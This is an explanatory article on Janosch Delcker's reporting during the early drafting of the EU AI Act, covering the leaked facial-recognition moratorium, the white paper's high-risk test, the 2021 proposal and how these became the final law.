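# Janosch Delcker's reporting on the early drafting of the EU AI Act

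## Who is Janosch Delcker, and which part of the drafting did he cover?

Janosch Delcker is a Berlin journalist who writes about artificial intelligence (AI) and politics. From January 2018 to November 2020 he was the AI correspondent in Europe for Politico, a politics and policy news organisation. During that time the European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), began work on the law that became the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). The Act bans some uses of AI, allows "high-risk" uses only if they meet legal requirements, and puts light duties or none on the rest.

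Delcker covered the early drafting of the EU AI Act, when the Commission was still asking what a law should contain. He had left Politico by the time the Commission's draft became public. Politico broke the story of the draft, and his new employer reported its publication a week later, but neither report carries his name.

### From German politics to AI

Delcker reported on politics before he covered technology. He holds a bachelor's degree from Humboldt University in Berlin and two master's degrees from New York, one in literature and one in political journalism. According to his Intercept author profile, *Janosch Delcker*, he moved back from New York to Berlin, his home town, in 2015 and became Politico's staff correspondent for German and European politics. His subjects there included the German parliament and security policy (Thompson, 2020, *Delcker to exit Politico*). Before Politico,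 he was a staff reporter at Spiegel Online and a fellow at Deutsche Welle (DW), Germany's international public broadcaster.

Delcker dates his first work on AI to the mid-2010s, when most people still saw the field as "blue sky research", with no practical use in view. In January 2018 Politico assigned him to cover AI full-time. He says Politico was the first major publication in the world to make such an appointment. *Janosch Delcker*, a speaker biography from the Berlin digital conference re:publica, makes the broader and less safe claim that he is "the world's first AI correspondent". The date of his appointment matters for the history of the AI Act because it means Politico had a reporter working only on AI two years before the Commission published its options for regulating it.

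He left at the end of November 2020, telling his Twitter followers that he was staying "on the tech beat". In February 2021 he became DW's chief technology correspondent, and he held the post until 2025. His DW author page, *Janosch Delcker*, lists technology governance among his subjects, so AI regulation remained within his field after the move.

The German publisher C.H. Beck released his first book, *Der Gedanken-Code* ("The Mind Code"), in September 2024. It is about AI that works with brain technology to analyse what people think and feel. According to re:publica's *#rp25 speaker Janosch Delcker*, he uses the book to propose "neuro rights" to protect mental privacy. Delcker spent five years on the research, so he began around 2019, in the middle of his time on Politico's AI beat. The book and the AI Act both deal with the use of machines to read people, but the book is not a history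 of the law.

### How an EU law begins

The Commission writes the proposal for a law of this kind, though governments and members of the European Parliament can ask for one, and did here. It may first publish a white paper, which sets out options and invites comment, and hold a public consultation. Officials then analyse the responses, assess the likely effects of the options (the "impact assessment") and draft the proposal. Unlike a white paper, the proposal contains legal articles, though they are not yet binding.

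The proposal goes to the European Parliament, which EU citizens elect, and to the Council of the EU, where ministers from the member states sit. Both can amend it. They decide "on an equal footing", according to the European Parliament's summary of the proposal, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). When their versions differ, negotiators from both meet with the Commission in talks called trilogues. The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state.

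For AI, the sequence began in 2019, when the German politician Ursula von der Leyen, campaigning to become president of the Commission, promised to propose legislation on AI within her first 100 days in office. JD Supra, a legal news site, reported the pledge after she won the post on 16 July. Out-Law News (2019), a service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, later quoted its aim of "a coordinated European approach on the human and ethical implications of artificial intelligence". DataIQ, a trade publication, noted that she was to take over from Jean-Claude Juncker on 1 December 2019. The 100 days therefore ended on 9 March 2020.

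Ursula von der Leyen met her hundred-day deadline only loosely. On 19 February 2020, her 81st day in office, the Commission published its white paper on AI, which was not legislation. It proposed legislation on 21 April 2021, almost seventeen months after she took office. In the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021), which accompanies the proposal, officials wrote that the text delivered on her commitment, but they did not mention the hundred days.

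She probably could not have kept the promise as she made it, because the consultation alone ran for more than a hundred days, from 19 February to 14 June 2020. According to the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the online survey covered measures to support the development and use of AI, options for regulating it, and questions of safety and liability. The Commission counted more than 1,200 responses to the survey, besides written submissions, from citizens inside and outside the EU, member states, companies, academics and civil society groups. In the memorandum, it described those who took part as "largely supportive of regulatory intervention". That summary may not be neutral, because the Commission ran the consultation itself and its president had already promised the law.

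The European Council and Parliament both made requests to the Commission about AI before Delcker left Politico. The European Council, where the EU's heads of state and government meet, is a different body from the Council of the EU. It discussed AI on 1 and 2 October 2020 and asked the Commission for a clear and objective definition of high-risk AI, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. Later that month Parliament adopted resolutions on the ethics of AI, on liability and on copyright. It attached to the ethics resolution, dated 20 October, the full text of a regulation it wanted the Commission to propose. This draft was public six months before the Commission's own, though it had no legal standing beyond a request.

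### Where Delcker's coverage stops

The table shows his posts alongside the steps in making the law. The later dates come from the Council of the EU and the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, an account of the law's passage.

| Date | The law | Delcker |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | No proposal yet | Becomes Politico's full-time AI correspondent |
| 19 February 2020 | White paper; consultation opens | At Politico |
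| 14 June 2020 | Consultation closes | At Politico |
| October 2020 | European Council and Parliament make their requests | At Politico |
| End of November 2020 | Commission is preparing the proposal | Leaves Politico |
| February 2021 | Commission is preparing the proposal | Joins DW |
| 14 April 2021 | Politico reports on a leaked draft of the proposal | At DW |
| 21 April 2021 | Commission publishes the proposal | At DW |
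| December 2022 | Council settles its position | At DW |
| June 2023 | Parliament settles its position; trilogues begin | At DW |
| 9 December 2023 | Negotiators reach a provisional agreement | At DW |
| March and May 2024 | Parliament, then the Council, approve the law | At DW |
| 1 August 2024 | AI Act enters into force | At DW; his book appears in September |
| 29 June 2026 | Council approves a delay of the high-risk rules, to December 2027 and August 2028 | No longer at DW |

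Delcker was at Politico for a little over nine of the fourteen months between the white paper and the proposal. He was there for the whole consultation but not for the final months, from December 2020 to April 2021, which ended with a proposed legal text.

Melissa Heikkilä, not Delcker, wrote the story that made that text public. *EU eyes strict rules for artificial intelligence* (Heikkilä, 2021) reported on 14 April 2021 that Politico had obtained a draft of the coming rules. Heikkilä had by then taken over Politico's AI coverage and its weekly AI newsletter, *AI: Decoded*. Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism, had announced her appointment.

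Other outlets picked up the story and credited Politico instead of the reporter. The technology magazine Verdict wrote that Politico had "first broke[n] the news" of the document. A reader of Verdict's article who remembered Delcker as Politico's AI correspondent could easily assume, wrongly, that the story was his.

The same mistake is possible with coverage from after his move to DW. DW's *EU unveils AI rules, seeking global standards* (2021), published on the day of the proposal, ends with two sets of staff initials, neither of them Delcker's, and the names of the news agencies AFP, AP and Reuters. Searches in English and German find no article on the proposal under his name, although he had been the broadcaster's chief technology correspondent for two months. He may well have discussed it on air, which would have left little written trace.

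Delcker's name does appear on a later piece, the video *How to regulate artificial intelligence* (Delcker, 2023), which DW published on 14 June 2023. The question in its description, what rules for AI should look like, concerns lawmakers around the world as well as those in Brussels. Parliament adopted its negotiating position on the AI Act that same month. The video shows that Delcker kept working on the question he had covered at Politico, but it is not evidence of what he reported in 2020.

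From here on, a story therefore counts as Delcker's only where a source names him as its writer, and otherwise as Politico's. This probably gives him too little credit, since he was the full-time AI correspondent for almost three years and must have written a good share of what other people cite simply as "Politico". But guessing would be worse, because even in those years others at Politico might also have written about AI. Before Heikkilä took over the beat, for example, her subjects there already included data and emerging technologies.

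### What a leaked draft can show

Press reports about the Commission's plans often relied on leaked drafts, and people tend to read too much into these. A genuine leaked draft proves that someone inside the institution had written certain words by the day the leak appeared, and it is sometimes the only evidence of an idea that was later dropped. Silicon UK, for example, citing Politico, described the April 2021 document as 81 pages long and quoted from it the words "indiscriminate surveillance of natural persons should be prohibited", with conditions attached. The leak showed that Commission officials had considered such a rule.

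A leak is much poorer evidence of what the institution had decided. The commissioners adopt a proposal together, and until they do, a draft is the work of officials. The copy that reaches a journalist may also be older than the story about it, with newer versions already circulating inside the institution. The person who leaked it usually had a reason, such as hoping that an outcry would get a clause removed or wanting to make one awkward to drop. The journalist may know the reason but seldom reports it.

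Science|Business' *EU considers sweeping new AI rules, with fines if companies don’t comply* (2021), published the day after Politico's story, said that the Commission could still amend the rules. Verdict expected the Commission to announce the proposals "or a version of them".

The maximum fines rose by half between the two versions. In the draft that Heikkilä described, companies that broke the rules faced fines of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover. A week later, DW reported fines of up to €30 million or 6%. The German law firm Heuking nevertheless called the leaked version "only slightly different" from the published one. This may be a fair view of the text as a whole, but for a company with a worldwide turnover of €1 billion, the percentage ceiling would have risen from €40 million to €60 million. Officials may have raised the fines in the last week, or earlier, in a version that Politico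 did not have.

Same-day news reports, like leaks, need careful reading, and only the official document is reliable for the wording of a rule. One sentence in DW's article can be read to mean that the Commission wanted to ban AI for job and credit scoring. Heikkilä had described CV-scanning and credit-scoring software as high-risk, which meant it would face extra scrutiny but would not be banned.

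The official document of April 2021 was itself a proposal, and even a reporter with a perfect copy of it could not have foreseen all the later changes. The AI Act entered into force more than three years later, and the text changed far more in that time than it had between the leak and the proposal. According to the European Parliament, the Council narrowed the definition of an AI system and extended a ban on "social scoring", the rating of people by their behaviour, to private companies. The final law also has rules for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and prohibits more practices than the Commission had proposed.

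A leaked draft of a white paper is even further from becoming law. A white paper puts options up for discussion, so deleting one from the draft withdraws a suggestion, not a proposed rule. The temporary ban on facial recognition in public spaces, which leaked while Delcker was at Politico, was a suggestion of this kind.

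## What was reported about a ban on facial recognition, and what became of it?

On 16 January 2020 Politico reported that EU leaders were considering a ban of up to five years on facial recognition in public spaces. The ban never got beyond a draft, and a version of the white paper dated five days later left it out. In April 2021 the Commission proposed a permanent but much narrower ban, covering only live identification by the police. That ban is now law, with exceptions.

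Delcker and Smith-Meyer's January story, *EU considers temporary ban on facial recognition in public spaces* (2020), cited "a draft document obtained by POLITICO". The American privacy group EPIC published a notice the same day, *EU Leaders to Consider Ban on Face Surveillance* (2020), which credits only Politico.

### What the January draft contained

Euractiv, Reuters and Bloomberg also obtained the draft, and the civil liberties group Statewatch put a copy online, so its wording is not in doubt. Stolton quoted the main passage in the Euractiv article *EU Commission Mulls Facial Recognition Ban In AI ‘White Paper’*. Officials had written that a future law could prohibit the use of facial recognition "by private or public actors in public spaces" for a fixed period, for example three to five years. The ban would allow time to find "a sound methodology for assessing the impacts of this technology"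 and ways of managing the risks.

Security projects and research and development could be exempt, according to Biometric Update's *EU considers 5-year facial recognition ban for public spaces*, a trade site's summary of the Reuters story. Depending on its wording, a security exemption might have allowed much of the police use that worried campaigners. The moratorium could still have disrupted national plans. Germany wanted automatic facial recognition at 134 railway stations and 14 airports, and France was planning a legal framework for adding it to video surveillance.

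The officials who drafted the moratorium did not recommend it. The second of their five options for regulating AI combined the ban with rules for public authorities. They wrote that the Commission was most likely to adopt a combination of three of the other options: binding rules for high-risk AI, changes to safety and liability law, and a system of public oversight. They called the ban "a far-reaching measure that might hamper the development and uptake of this technology", as quoted in Fortune's *Europe is mulling tough new limits on the use of facial recognition*, which drew on Bloomberg's copy. Statewatch's *EU mulls five-year ban on facial recognition tech in public areas* pointed out that they preferred to fully enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

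Politico's opening line, that leaders were "considering" a ban, was accurate, but anyone who read only that line would have overestimated the ban's chances.

### How the moratorium disappeared

The leaked text was already at least two weeks old. Agence Europe's *European Commission abandons idea of a moratorium on facial recognition* dates it to December and compares it with a new draft of 21 January, in which officials no longer mentioned a moratorium. They wrote instead that mass surveillance would need "clear criteria" for deciding whom to identify, and that some systems might have to meet accuracy standards.

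The law firm Mayer Brown (2020) noted that the Commission had dropped the ban after "various stakeholders" objected to the leaked draft. That order of events is right, but five days is a short time for lobbying to change a Commission text, and the drafters had argued against the ban before anyone outside the Commission complained. The leak may have hastened a decision that was coming anyway.

Margrethe Vestager, the Commission vice-president in charge of digital policy, presented the change as a delay. At a press event on 13 February, she said the white paper would amount to "let's pause and figure out" whether any circumstances justified remote facial recognition. But only the Commission's own decision was on hold. Police forces could keep using the technology under national law, and Reich, writing for the campaign group Liberties in *EU Commission Embraces Remote Facial Recognition?*, predicted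 that they would increasingly use it as they saw fit.

In its white paper of 19 February, the European Commission classed every use of remote biometric identification as "high-risk", without applying the general test for other AI. Remote biometric identification means checking many people's faces, fingerprints or other features against a database, at a distance and in public. It does not include authentication, such as an airport gate that compares one traveller with one passport photograph. High-risk systems would have to meet requirements on training data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight, and pass a conformity assessment before use.

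The Commission also noted that EU law already restricted the practice. The GDPR bars processing biometric data to identify someone except on limited grounds, chiefly substantial public interest. A separate directive on police data allows it only when strictly necessary. On the question of a ban, the Commission promised a "broad European debate" about the circumstances, "if any", that might justify such identification in public places.

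The words "if any" left a ban possible. On 3 September 2020 Marcel Kolaja, a Pirate Party member of the European Parliament, asked about one in committee. Kilian Gross, a Commission official working on AI, replied that "nothing is excluded", and that the Commission might disallow facial recognition in certain cases or areas, "or even temporarily". Biometric Update's *European Commission hasn’t completely ruled out biometric facial recognition ban* adds his figure that 28% of respondents to the white paper consultation wanted a ban on remote biometric identification in public spaces. People chose whether to respond, so the figure doesn't show what Europeans in general thought. The question was still open when Delcker left Politico that November.

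### The ban proposed in April 2021

The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 brought back a ban. Its reasons appear in *Facial Recognition-Related Provisions in the Draft AI Regulation* (2021), a collection of extracts prepared for a workshop. Officials wrote that live identification may "evoke a feeling of constant surveillance" and discourage people from exercising their freedom of assembly. They added that because the results are immediate, there is little chance to check or correct them before the police act.

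The rule prohibited "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. Real-time meant without significant delay, and police could not escape the ban by adding a short one. Publicly accessible spaces included shops, cinemas and most transport buildings as well as streets, but not homes, offices or anything online. The police could use the technology only where strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

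- a targeted search for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a terrorist attack;
- detecting, locating, identifying or prosecuting a perpetrator or suspect of one of 32 listed offences, if it carried a maximum sentence of at least three years in the country concerned.

Each use needed permission from a judge or an independent administrative authority, although in an emergency the police could start and request it afterwards. The exceptions applied only in countries that wrote them into their own law, and each country could adopt all, some or none of them.

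The third exception was the widest. The 32 offences included terrorism and murder, but also swindling and product counterfeiting. Ni Loideain (2021), a legal scholar, considered the permitted purposes so broad that she headed her comments "No ban on law enforcement use of live facial recognition". The heading overstates what the text allowed, because police still needed a national law and permission for each use, but it would be a fair warning about a country that adopted every exception and whose judges seldom refused permission.

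Other critics looked at what the ban left out. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) identifies three gaps. Companies in the EU could still sell systems abroad that police at home could not lawfully use. Police could still identify people from recordings, for instance after a protest. The ban also did not cover live identification for purposes other than law enforcement, such as crowd control. In all these cases the systems would be high-risk. Unlike most high-risk AI, they would generally need a conformity assessment by an outside body, unless the maker had fully applied recognised technical standards.

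The moratorium in the January draft would have been wider, because it covered shops and stadiums as well as the police, but possibly weaker, because it would have expired and might have exempted security.

### Searching a station for a missing child

Suppose a nine-year-old disappears, and the police want to compare the child's photograph with every face that passes the cameras at a main railway station.

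The moratorium in the January draft would have barred the police, for three to five years, from using facial recognition to look for a missing child in a station, because the police are a public body and a station is a public space. The possible exemption for security might have allowed the search, but it is unclear whether a missing child would have counted as a security matter.

If the Commission had turned the white paper into law unchanged, the police could have searched with facial recognition if the system met the high-risk requirements and they could show that using it was strictly necessary under the existing police data directive. The Commission had not yet said whether looking for a child was among the circumstances that might justify the technology.

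The proposal mentions missing children, but the police could search for one with the system only if their country had passed a law permitting such searches. They would also have to apply to a judge with evidence that the search was necessary, and accept limits on where and how long they scanned. If the child might be on a train within minutes, they could start at once and apply to the judge as soon as possible. The database would have to suit the purpose, which here presumably means the child's photograph and not a national list of wanted people.

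In a country without such a law, the live search would be illegal no matter how urgent it was. Police there could still run the previous day's recordings through the same software, subject to the high-risk rules and data protection law.

### The case for police use and the case for a full ban

The governments of France, Finland, the Czech Republic and Denmark were among those that defended police use of facial recognition in public spaces. *Facial Recognition in the Draft European AI Regulation* reports that they argued important reasons of public security justified the technology if strict legal conditions and safeguards applied. The search for a missing child is probably their best example. Live facial recognition could save the child's life, a search of recordings might come too late, and the police have no reason to continue once they find the child. The Commission similarly wrote that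 the public interest outweighs the risks in the three excepted situations.

Opponents reply that no such search is really targeted. To find one face, the system has to process the face of everyone who walks past, and the police usually do not know whether the person they want is there. *Show Your Face and AI Tells Who You Are*, an explainer from the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, calls this mass surveillance for that reason. It also cites a trial at Berlin's Südkreuz station in which the software wrongly flagged about one person in 200 as wanted, or some 600 people a day.

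The Südkreuz figure is a weaker objection to the child search than it seems, because a system that compares passers-by with one photograph has fewer chances of a false match than one that uses a long watchlist. Better software would reduce the errors further, though AlgorithmWatch notes that facial recognition makes more errors with women and people with dark skin.

Accuracy does not answer the objection about deterrence, however. Cameras that can find a child can also pick out a demonstrator, and people in the station cannot tell whom the cameras are searching for. AlgorithmWatch cites Argentina, where, before a large demonstration, the government threatened to identify protesters by their faces and cut their benefits, and few people turned up. Requiring a court order for each search would help only if people trusted the authorities to respect it.

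Forty members of the European Parliament, from several parties, asked the Commission to explicitly ban remote biometric identification in public spaces. They also protested an exemption for the police and for private operators acting on their behalf, according to MLex's *EU plan for AI regulatory framework unveiled to chorus of concerns* (2021). They wrote after the April leak but before the Commission published the proposal, so they were objecting to the leaked wording.

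The EU's data protection authorities joined them on 21 June 2021. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who monitors the EU's own institutions, called for a general ban on facial recognition in publicly accessible spaces. They wanted the ban to cover gait, voice and other features too, and to apply "in any context", so that it would bind shops as well as police. Their heads said in a statement, quoted by Meyer (2021) in *Europe’s privacy regulators call for a ban on facial recognition*, that remote identification in publicly accessible spaces "means the end of anonymity in those places". Their opinion was advisory, so it could not change the text.

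Parliament could change the draft law, and in October 2021 its members voted 403 to 259 to keep a call for a ban on police use of biometric data "that leads to mass surveillance". Biometric Update's *European Parliament wants to keep option for biometrics surveillance ban* attributes that tally to one member.

### The rule in the AI Act

By contrast, a November 2021 text from the Council, which represents the governments, extended the purposes for which police could use live identification, according to Biometric Update's *Mass biometric surveillance in the EU private sector*. *Remote biometric identification* (2023), a guide by the campaign network EDRi, argues that the position ministers agreed in December 2022 would also have weakened the ban. Parliament entered the final talks in 2023 having voted for a total ban. During the talks, its negotiators considered accepting limited police use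 in return for concessions elsewhere, according to Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions*.

The result, Article 5(1)(h) of the AI Act, keeps the structure of the Commission's proposal. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, sets out the current exceptions. The first covers victims of abduction, trafficking and sexual exploitation, and missing persons of any age. The second still covers imminent threats to life, but a terrorist threat need only be "genuine and foreseeable". The third covers suspects, whose alleged offence must now carry a maximum sentence of at least four years instead of three, and be on a list annexed to the Act.

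The Act also requires police to assess the effect on fundamental rights beforehand and register the system in an EU database. If they start without permission in an emergency, they must request it within 24 hours. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If a country treats missing-person inquiries as administrative rather than criminal matters, the ban does not apply to a search for a missing child, and the GDPR governs the search instead.

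The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Each member state that wants to use the exceptions must still pass its own law specifying the purposes, the offences and the authority that gives permission, so a search that is lawful in one country may be illegal in another. The Commission had not yet published the template for the rights assessment in spring 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

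The ban does not cover identification from recordings or live identification by private companies for their own purposes. The Act treats both as high-risk, but because of the 2026 delay, its requirements for high-risk systems will not apply to them before December 2027. Until then, the main limits on both are data protection law and any rules individual countries have added to it.

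## How did the Commission decide which AI was high-risk?

By the summer of 2020 the Commission had published a test for high-risk AI but was not yet sure of it. In *AI rules needed more than ever, says top EU official*, Delcker reported that Margrethe Vestager admitted it was "not an easy thing" to define which systems were high-risk. Four months later the Commission dropped the test. Its April 2021 proposal relied instead on existing product safety law and a list of named uses, as the AI Act still does.

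Delcker's report is undated. Vestager made the remark in a speech on 30 June 2020, according to MLex's *AI consultation yet to find 'silver bullet' to discern high-risk applications* (2020), so Delcker probably wrote the report that day or soon after.

Delcker and MLex disagree about what people had told the Commission. According to Delcker's paraphrase, many of them thought the Commission had its answer ready, but MLex reports that few believed it had "already found the silver bullet" for separating high-risk from low-risk AI. MLex is probably right, since it quotes the speech and several of the published responses criticised the test.

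Delcker's figure of around 1,200 responses was rounded from 1,215, according to slides by Scalzo (2021), a Commission official. Citizens sent 406 of them, businesses 352, civil society groups 160, academics 152 and public authorities 73.

Agence Europe's *Margrethe Vestager and Thierry Breton give a taste of their plans* reported that Vestager had already expressed doubts before the white paper came out, telling members of the European Parliament "We don't have an answer yet" when discussing how to decide which AI was high-risk. At the same meeting, Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, suggested that health should count as a high-risk area.

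### The white paper's two-part test

Under the European Commission's white paper, an AI system was high-risk only if it met two conditions. First, it had to be used in a sector where significant risks were likely, such as healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector, including border control and the courts. The law would contain a complete list of these sectors. Second, the particular use also had to be likely to create significant risks. Officials suggested judging this by whether it could injure or kill people, cause serious damage, change someone's legal rights, or have consequences that a person could not reasonably avoid.

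A hospital might use one AI program to look for tumours in scans and another to book appointments. Both meet the first condition because healthcare is a listed sector. The scanning program also meets the second condition, and is therefore high-risk, because a patient may die if it misses a tumour. The Commission gave appointment booking as an example of software that does not meet the second condition. Officials wrote that a flaw in it would "normally not pose risks of such significance" as to justify legislation.

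The Commission named remote biometric identification, recruitment, decisions that affect workers' rights and other intrusive surveillance as uses that would count as high-risk in every sector. It also considered adding some uses that affect consumers. If recruitment had not been included, a supermarket chain could have used software to reject job applicants without meeting any of the new requirements, because retail was not among the sectors that the Commission mentioned.

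### What high-risk AI would have to do

For the program that reads scans, the white paper's requirements would have meant roughly this:

- **Training data:** the developer uses data that cover all the relevant situations and adequately represent, for example, both sexes and different ethnic groups.
- **Records:** the developer documents the data, the programming and the testing, and in some cases keeps the data themselves, so that inspectors can trace a bad decision.
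- **Information:** the hospital learns what the program is for, how accurate it should be and under what conditions it works.
- **Accuracy and robustness:** the program gives reproducible results, copes with errors and resists attempts to manipulate it.
- **Human oversight:** people can check what the program does and intervene.

The Commission left open how much human oversight a system would need. A person might have to approve the refusal of a social security benefit before it took effect, while the refusal of a credit card could take effect at once if someone could review it afterwards. A driverless car might need only a stop button.

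The Commission wanted each duty to fall on whoever could best deal with the risk, so a program's developer would be responsible for its design, and a hospital using it would be responsible for some of the risks of use. The conformity assessment could include checks of the algorithm and the training data. A system that kept learning might need several assessments. If a system failed an assessment because of its data, the developer might have to retrain it in the EU.

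None of this would bind the maker of the booking program. It could apply for a voluntary quality label by accepting the same requirements or a similar set written for the purpose, but those requirements would become binding once it used the label. DIGITALEUROPE (2020), a technology industry association, thought that such a label might have value but "seems premature at this phase". The 2021 proposal dropped the label. Scalzo explained that makers of AI that was not high-risk could instead sign up to voluntary codes of conduct.

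### Why the Commission dropped the test

AlgorithmWatch's *EU Commission publishes white paper on AI regulation 20 days before schedule* called the definition "slightly tautological" because it effectively classed AI as high-risk if it carried significant risks in a sector where one expects significant risks. That is a fair description of the wording, but the finished law would have named the sectors, so only the condition that the AI itself carry significant risks would have stayed vague.

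The Scottish Government raised a more serious objection in its paper *European Commission white paper on artificial intelligence*. Officials agreed that recruitment and surveillance deserved particular scrutiny but doubted that any simple test could divide all AI in two, because risk can depend on context. Their example was a medical booking system, which the Commission had used as an example of harmless software. It is easy to imagine such a system causing serious harm. If it gave later appointments to people who had missed one before, it could delay a cancer diagnosis by weeks.

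The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, also wanted the Commission to revise the definition. It published its opinion on 23 July 2020, three weeks after Vestager's speech, according to Agence Europe's *EESC recommends that definition of risk related to artificial intelligence be reviewed*.

The case for the test was that companies could understand it. A firm outside the listed sectors would know at once that the requirements did not apply to it, unless its product fell under one of the exceptions. A narrow test also kept costs down for companies it did not cover. Vestager said that most contributors agreed with concentrating on high-risk AI. In the consultation, 42.5% supported limiting the new requirements to high-risk AI and 30.6% had doubts, so supporters were a majority only among those who took a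 side (58%). Small and medium-sized companies favoured the limit by 51% to 21%, while more civil society groups opposed it than supported it.

Vestager confirmed the change of plan to two committees of the European Parliament on 27 October 2020. The Commission would consider only how people used a system and no longer its sector, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Commission is abandoning idea of cumulative criteria* (2020). In its resolution on the ethics of AI a week earlier, Parliament had asked to keep the two-part method, with employment, education, finance and defence among the risky sectors.

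Commission officials had concluded that broad sectors were little help in identifying dangerous uses. Software that manages court documents is low-risk even though justice is a sensitive sector, and a system can be dangerous in an unlisted sector. The white paper had already allowed for the second case with its exceptions. The test Delcker had described in June was therefore out of date a month before he left Politico.

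### Product law and a list of uses

Under the Commission's April 2021 proposal, an AI system was high-risk if it was a product, or the safety component of a product, that already needed a conformity assessment by an outside body under existing product safety law. It was also high-risk if its use appeared on a list annexed to the proposal, which consisted mainly of uses that threatened people's rights.

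To draw up the list, officials started from 132 examples of AI use in a draft international standard and added others from the consultation and from Parliament's resolution. They judged each by criteria including how widely people used the system, how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect, whether those people could opt out and whether anyone could undo the result. They also asked whether existing law dealt with the problem.

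The Commission's list largely matched Parliament's, which included recruitment, the grading of students and the granting of loans. Officials left out some of Parliament's other suggestions. They argued that share trading by algorithm already had detailed rules and that military AI belonged to foreign and security policy. They also found too little evidence that AI had caused harm in taxation.

Orssich (2021), a Commission official who presented the proposal that June, gave recruitment and medical devices as her examples of high-risk AI. Her slides also included the reassurance that "most AI systems will not be high-risk".

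The new method gives the same answers for the hospital, but they no longer depend on healthcare being a sensitive sector. Software that a manufacturer intends for medical use is legally a medical device, so the program that reads scans is high-risk if the rules for medical devices require an outside assessment. If the rules let the manufacturer certify it alone, the product route does not apply. The booking program has no medical purpose and is not among the listed uses, so it is not high-risk.

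Recruitment software, an exception in the white paper, became an ordinary case. It is high-risk because it is on the list, whether the employer is a hospital or a supermarket. The checks would be lighter than for the scans, though, because the developer could generally carry out the conformity assessment itself and then enter the system in an EU database, while a medical device that needed an outside assessor would still need one.

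A fixed list will always miss some uses, and the Scottish Government's objection applies more strongly to it than to the white paper, where the list only supplied the exceptions. Officials acknowledged that "robust and representative evidence" of harm from AI was scarce, so they were choosing uses partly based on harm that nobody had yet measured. If booking software turned out to delay urgent treatment, a hospital could keep using it without meeting the high-risk requirements until somebody changed the list.

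The Commission replied that it could extend the list itself, within set limits, without a new law from Parliament and the Council. Officials had also considered writing only general criteria into the law and leaving each company to assess its own product. They accepted that this might catch dangerous uses the Commission had missed, but rejected it because it would raise companies' costs and leave them unsure whether the rules applied to them. Using a list was reasonable for a law with large fines, but it left the Commission responsible for noticing new dangers.

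### What the AI Act changed

The AI Act keeps both routes, but under Article 6(3), a system with a listed use is not high-risk if it meets certain conditions and poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A program that only puts job applications in order of arrival might be exempt, but one that ranks the applicants almost certainly would not be.

The developer makes this judgement itself, so the Act brings back part of the self-assessment that officials had rejected in 2021. As safeguards, the developer must document its reasons before selling the system, show them to the national authorities on request and register the system in the EU database. The registration requirement nearly disappeared during the 2026 revision of the Act, but Parliament and the governments "reinstated" it in their negotiations, according to the Council of the EU.

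The boundary remained unclear even after the law entered into force. In 2025, five years after Vestager's speech, the Commission held another consultation on how to decide when a system is high-risk and what terms such as "safety component" and "intended purpose" mean, according to AAE's *European Commission Consultation on High-Risk AI Systems* (2025), a summary from Europe's actuarial association.

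The 2026 revision settled part of this question by narrowing the product route. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) treats AI as a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not count, even if the product needs an outside assessment. The developer states the intended purpose, so much depends on whether the authorities are willing to challenge that statement.

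The same law postponed the high-risk requirements, which were due on 2 August 2026. Stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027 and AI in products until 2 August 2028, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The law entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), six days before the old deadline.

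Lawmakers gave two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national arrangements for supervision and conformity assessment. In 2021, Commission officials assumed that a large set of standards would be ready within three or four years, in time for the law to apply. Without them, developers would have had to work out for themselves what requirements such as "sufficiently representative" training data meant, and risk a fine if they were wrong. The delay harms the people these systems judge, such as job applicants.

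## What did governments, companies and campaigners want from the law?

Few of the governments, companies and campaigners who tried to shape the AI Act opposed a law outright. Fourteen governments and many companies wanted binding rules for as few uses of AI as possible, while campaigners wanted the EU to ban some uses. In its April 2021 proposal, the Commission kept the binding rules fairly narrow and left out the voluntary label the governments had asked for. It also proposed a few bans, with large gaps.

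### Ethics as a way to compete

European politicians were presenting ethics as a competitive advantage well before the white paper. In April 2018 Politico began an article by calling ethics Europe's "secret weapon" in the AI race against the United States and China, according to *In Global AI Race, Europe Pins Hopes on Ethics* (2018), a notice from the Dutch research institute Delft Design for Values.

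Politico returned to the subject in March 2019 with "Europe's silver bullet in global AI battle: Ethics". Daniel Castro, of the American think tank ITIF, told Politico that the EU's approach was "naive" and that Europe would lose. In ITIF's *Europe's Silver Bullet in Global AI battle* (2019), he compares Europe to a racing driver who is more ethical than his rivals but has a slower car. Delcker may have written both articles, but neither notice includes the writer's name.

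The Euronews commentary *Europe will be left behind if it focuses on ethics* (August 2019) added that people disagree about what is ethical, so it was unclear what "more ethical" AI would be. It quotes Andrus Ansip, a former Commission vice-president, who had called ethical AI "a win-win proposition".

Castro's racing comparison leaves out that the EU's rules apply to every competitor in its market. Most multinational companies need access to the single market and have to meet EU standards to get it. *Harnessing artificial intelligence*, a paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations, gives the example of Microsoft, which the EU forced to unbundle its browser. The paper recommends treating regulation as a fourth ingredient of success in AI, after talent, data and hardware. It also reports that venture capital investment in 2016 was about €6.5 billion in the EU, compared with €39.4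 billion in the United States.

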